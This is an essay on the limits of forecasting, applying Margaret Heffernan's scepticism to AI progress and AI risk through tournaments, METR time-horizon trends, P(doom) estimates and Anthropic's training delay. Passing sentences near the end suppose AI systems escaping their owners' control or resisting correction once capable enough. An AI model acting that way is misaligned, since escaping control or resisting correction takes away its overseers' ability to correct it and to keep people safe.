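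*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argues that scenarios and forecasts make up for each other's weaknesses. Scenarios broaden people's thinking but don't tell them which future to expect. Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely when they should make it seem less likely. For example, people may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more probable than a war with China from any cause. Forecasts are narrow, because a precise question covers only a small part of what a government needs to know.

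Their solution is to write a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. They use the research organisation RAND's four futures for China in 2050, which range from "triumphant" to "imploding". One question for the triumphant future is whether China will control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, and another is whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. Forecasters put a probability on each. If the probability for the island rises from 10% to 20%, the navy may want to know, but nobody should change national strategy because of it. If most of the probabilities in the cluster shift toward the scenario, it has become more likely and deserves more preparation. These shifts can give warning before any of the events happen.

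This would suit Heffernan's approach quite well. A company could keep most of its questions within the 400 days she allows and use the answers to decide where to put its spare money.

The difficulty is linking the questions to the distant future. Good forecasters can say how likely China is to take an island this year, but somebody has to judge how much that reveals about 2050, and nobody can score that judgment for decades. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, acknowledge that several forecasting specialists who commented on the proposal doubted that the two methods would work together under deep uncertainty. RAND has since taken up the idea. *Integrated strategic forecasting* describes a five-step method, developed with Metaculus, in which subject experts and forecasters jointly identify which uncertainties matter most to a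 decision.

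## What does her argument mean for forecasts of AI progress and AI risk?

Heffernan has said more about the people who make claims about AI's future than about that future. In the interview with Aubrey, she said that the "rhetoric of inevitability" is central to Silicon Valley propaganda, and that it comes "dressed up as a forecast, which it is not. It is marketing." She was answering a question about personal data and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, before ChatGPT existed. INET's *Is Silicon Valley Nudging Us Towards an Authoritarian Future?* reports a related charge, that technology companies have moved from predicting people's behaviour to steering it "under the guise of prediction". Others have since extended her point to AI. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, which attacks claims that AI is inevitable, quotes her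 line that anyone claiming to know the future "is just trying to own it".

Heffernan's recent remarks on AI are mostly about the present. In 2025 she warned executives to "beware miracle cures, and their evangelists", arguing that a good decision needs an explanation people can follow and that AI systems rarely supply one. In *AI vs Artists*, Heffernan (2025) complained that the debate had split between a "leisure-filled paradise" and a savage world of AI masters and slaves. She was more concerned about companies training AI on artists' work without paying the artists.

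Heffernan does not appear to have published a view on when AI will match human abilities, or on whether it could cause human extinction. None of the titles listed on her *Articles & Interviews* page is about either question, so her view on when AI will reach that level can only be inferred. If nobody can see more than 400 days ahead, a forecast of human-level AI in 2032 is useless for planning, and governments should prepare for several different AI futures. She would presumably distrust such a forecast even more if it came from a company selling AI.

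### How well have people forecast AI?

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes over the summer of 2022. They forecast alone at first, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons to try to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%, and months of argument did little to close the gap between the two groups.

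Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked about AI progress over the next few years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked these shorter-range forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

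Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' smaller error doesn't show that they are right about extinction. The Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the short-range questions, and it found no link between people's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. Someone can be right that AI will soon win medals and wrong about what it will do afterwards. Still, a superforecaster whose low estimate of extinction risk by 2100 depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

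More recent forecasts have the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they passed $100 billion in July.

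The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025, he had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

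These results support Heffernan's doubts about expert foresight, but her 400-day limit was too long for this kind of question. AI passed Todd's FrontierMath figure within about 150 days of his forecast, so he was wrong well within the period in which she thinks careful forecasters can predict accurately.

Her distinction between complicated and complex systems doesn't predict where forecasters went wrong either. AI scores were rising along fairly regular trends, and forecasters still mispredicted them. The wider economy is a far better example of a complex system, yet Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. That was an easy forecast, though, because it only required them to predict little change.

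Todd's tally probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. He published it in October, when many of the forecasts still had two months to run. A low forecast fails as soon as AI passes it, but a high one can fail only at its deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue from leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, looked too high but had not yet failed. The ten misses are also not independent evidence, because they have a common cause. A forecaster who misjudged the general speed of AI in early 2025 would have missed on mathematics, programming and revenue together.

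Other forecasters did quite well over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with actual scores at the end of 2025. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the actual score was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Todd forecast a year further ahead than they did and still predicted a lower score on FrontierMath, so who made the forecast mattered at least as much as how far ahead it was.

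### Can marketing be accurate?

The company leaders' record fits poorly with Heffernan's argument. They had the most to gain from exciting predictions, so by her reasoning their predictions should have been among the least reliable. According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A year's delay on a six-month promise is a sizeable error, but the leaders were right about the direction and scale of what was coming when more neutral forecasters were not.

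One reason is that they see models before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered. Another is that they can help make their forecasts come true. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a prediction by a technology executive is really a command, which works only if enough people obey it. Customers who believe that AI will soon do most office work buy it and reorganise around it, and investors pay for more data centres. This could explain much of the revenue. It explains the mathematics less well, because believing in a proof doesn't make it valid, although investors' belief did help pay for the computers that found it.

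Luck is a third possibility. People who always predict rapid progress will look wise whenever progress is rapid, much as Babson looked wise in 1929. A slower year would better test whether the leaders can predict when progress will be fast and when it will be slow.

Heffernan may still be right that talk of inevitability is marketing. "This is happening and you can't stop it" has no date or probability, and its purpose is to discourage people from objecting. But people can check a claim like "AI will do this by next December", even if the speaker hopes to make money from it. A speaker's motive is a good reason to look up their past forecasts and ask what they have left out, but it isn't enough to show that the forecast is wrong.

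Independent forecasters weren't always accurate, but some of the good forecasts came from people without a financial interest. Many people thought *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was extreme. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier studied the Good Judgment Project's practices. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

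### Extending the trend

AI progress can also show how quickly a forecast loses its value. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. "Task time horizon" is a clearer name, because the measure has nothing to do with how far ahead anyone can forecast.

In March 2025 the best task time horizon was about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalls that the original data showed it doubling around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the two rates give these projections:

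| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 44 hours | 70 hours | 1.6 |
| 400 days | 99 hours | 339 hours | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 950 hours | 28,000 hours | 29 |
| 5 years | 10,000 hours | 2.8 million hours | 270 |

After 400 days the projections differ by a factor of 3.4, which is a lot, but a manager could still use them. After five years they differ by a factor of about 270. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take one person five years, and the faster rate to tasks that would take 1,400 years. A small disagreement about the rate has grown into an enormous one about the result, which is probably the best support AI forecasting offers for Heffernan's view of long-range plans.

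The same two rates give much closer answers if the question is about a date. A task time horizon of 2,000 hours would arrive in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and in summer 2030 at the slower one, less than two years later. A government that wants to know whether to prepare for such systems within five years gets the same answer from both rates, but neither is useful to a company that has to say exactly what AI will be able to do in November 2031.

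Actual progress could fall outside both lines. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By November it had not slowed, since time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this has already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

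The measurements also have problems. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Most of the tasks also have answers that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. For the longest tasks in the table, the measure may stop making sense. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), also by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that hardly any task inherently takes a year. Most large projects consist of many shorter tasks. An AI that could reliably do two weeks' work might therefore be able to keep working on a project of any size, if it could also fit the tasks together.

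Cotra's post also shows the risk of overcorrecting a forecast. In January 2026 she forecast a task time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from five to 66 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast now looks much better than her revision.

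None of this is a reason to expect slow change. People who distrust forecasts often assume that next year will resemble this one, but that is also a forecast, and it has recently been a bad one for AI. Todd made a milder version of this mistake in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress followed the new one. Even the slower rate in the table multiplies the task time horizon by 380 in five years. If the two rates are equally likely, the average outcome is about half the fast result, which is still many times the slow one. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore makes very rapid change harder to rule out.

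### Putting a number on catastrophe

We can score a forecast of AI's abilities within a few years, but not a probability of human extinction, which AI researchers call P(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

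Harford agrees with the second half of that. Tetlock made forecasting respectable by setting deadlines and then checking who was right, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. Harford suspects that people often exchange these numbers as small talk or to get attention. He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells how a mainframe computer company carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government given an estimate of "10%" still wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses, attacks on power grids or systems that escape their owners' control.

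Heffernan would probably agree with all of this. The best reason to state a number is that people otherwise usually fall back on a vague phrase. If two people both call AI "a serious risk", one may put the chance of extinction at 0.5% and the other at 40%, and neither will notice that they disagree. Karger and colleagues found the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts only because they had both groups write down their estimates.

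A very rough number can also be good enough for some decisions. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to an average of 30 million deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. A government that accepted either figure would have good reason to pay for safety research and outside inspections, which cost little by comparison. The difference matters much more for a measure like halting AI development for decades, which might itself cause millions of deaths by delaying medical advances. Whether a halt is justified could depend on whether the true figure is nearer 0.38% or 3%, and nobody can say which.

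Tetlock is involved in an attempt to make such numbers easier to test. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well as large ones, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check whether the smaller disasters happen as often as forecast. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

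Small disasters are better evidence about a large one when both have the same causes. Engineers can learn a good deal about major floods from minor ones for this reason, but decades without a small nuclear war are much weaker evidence about the chance of a large one. If AI systems caused serious harm only once they had become capable enough to resist correction, there might be few smaller cases to learn from, and a reassuring score on the thousand-death questions would be misleading. The AI forecasters have also earned their reputation on questions a few months ahead, so there is no special reason to trust their figures for 2050.

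### A six-week delay

Anthropic has taken two steps that look like preparation in Heffernan's sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, a rule it describes as an experiment. Heffernan recommends both slack and experiments, but a company racing its competitors has little of either.

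The delay will probably slow AI very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and is only one of several companies developing such systems. At the current rate measured by METR, task time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks but by less than 2% in two or three days.

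That estimate is itself a forecast, and nobody will ever be able to check it because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept to its original schedule. It also doesn't measure what the delay is supposed to achieve. Stocking extra ventilators helps a hospital prepare for an epidemic without postponing it, and Anthropic's six weeks could likewise be worthwhile if they leave it better able to prevent theft of the model or to notice when the model misbehaves. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how much security work remains and how soon the dangerous capabilities will arrive.
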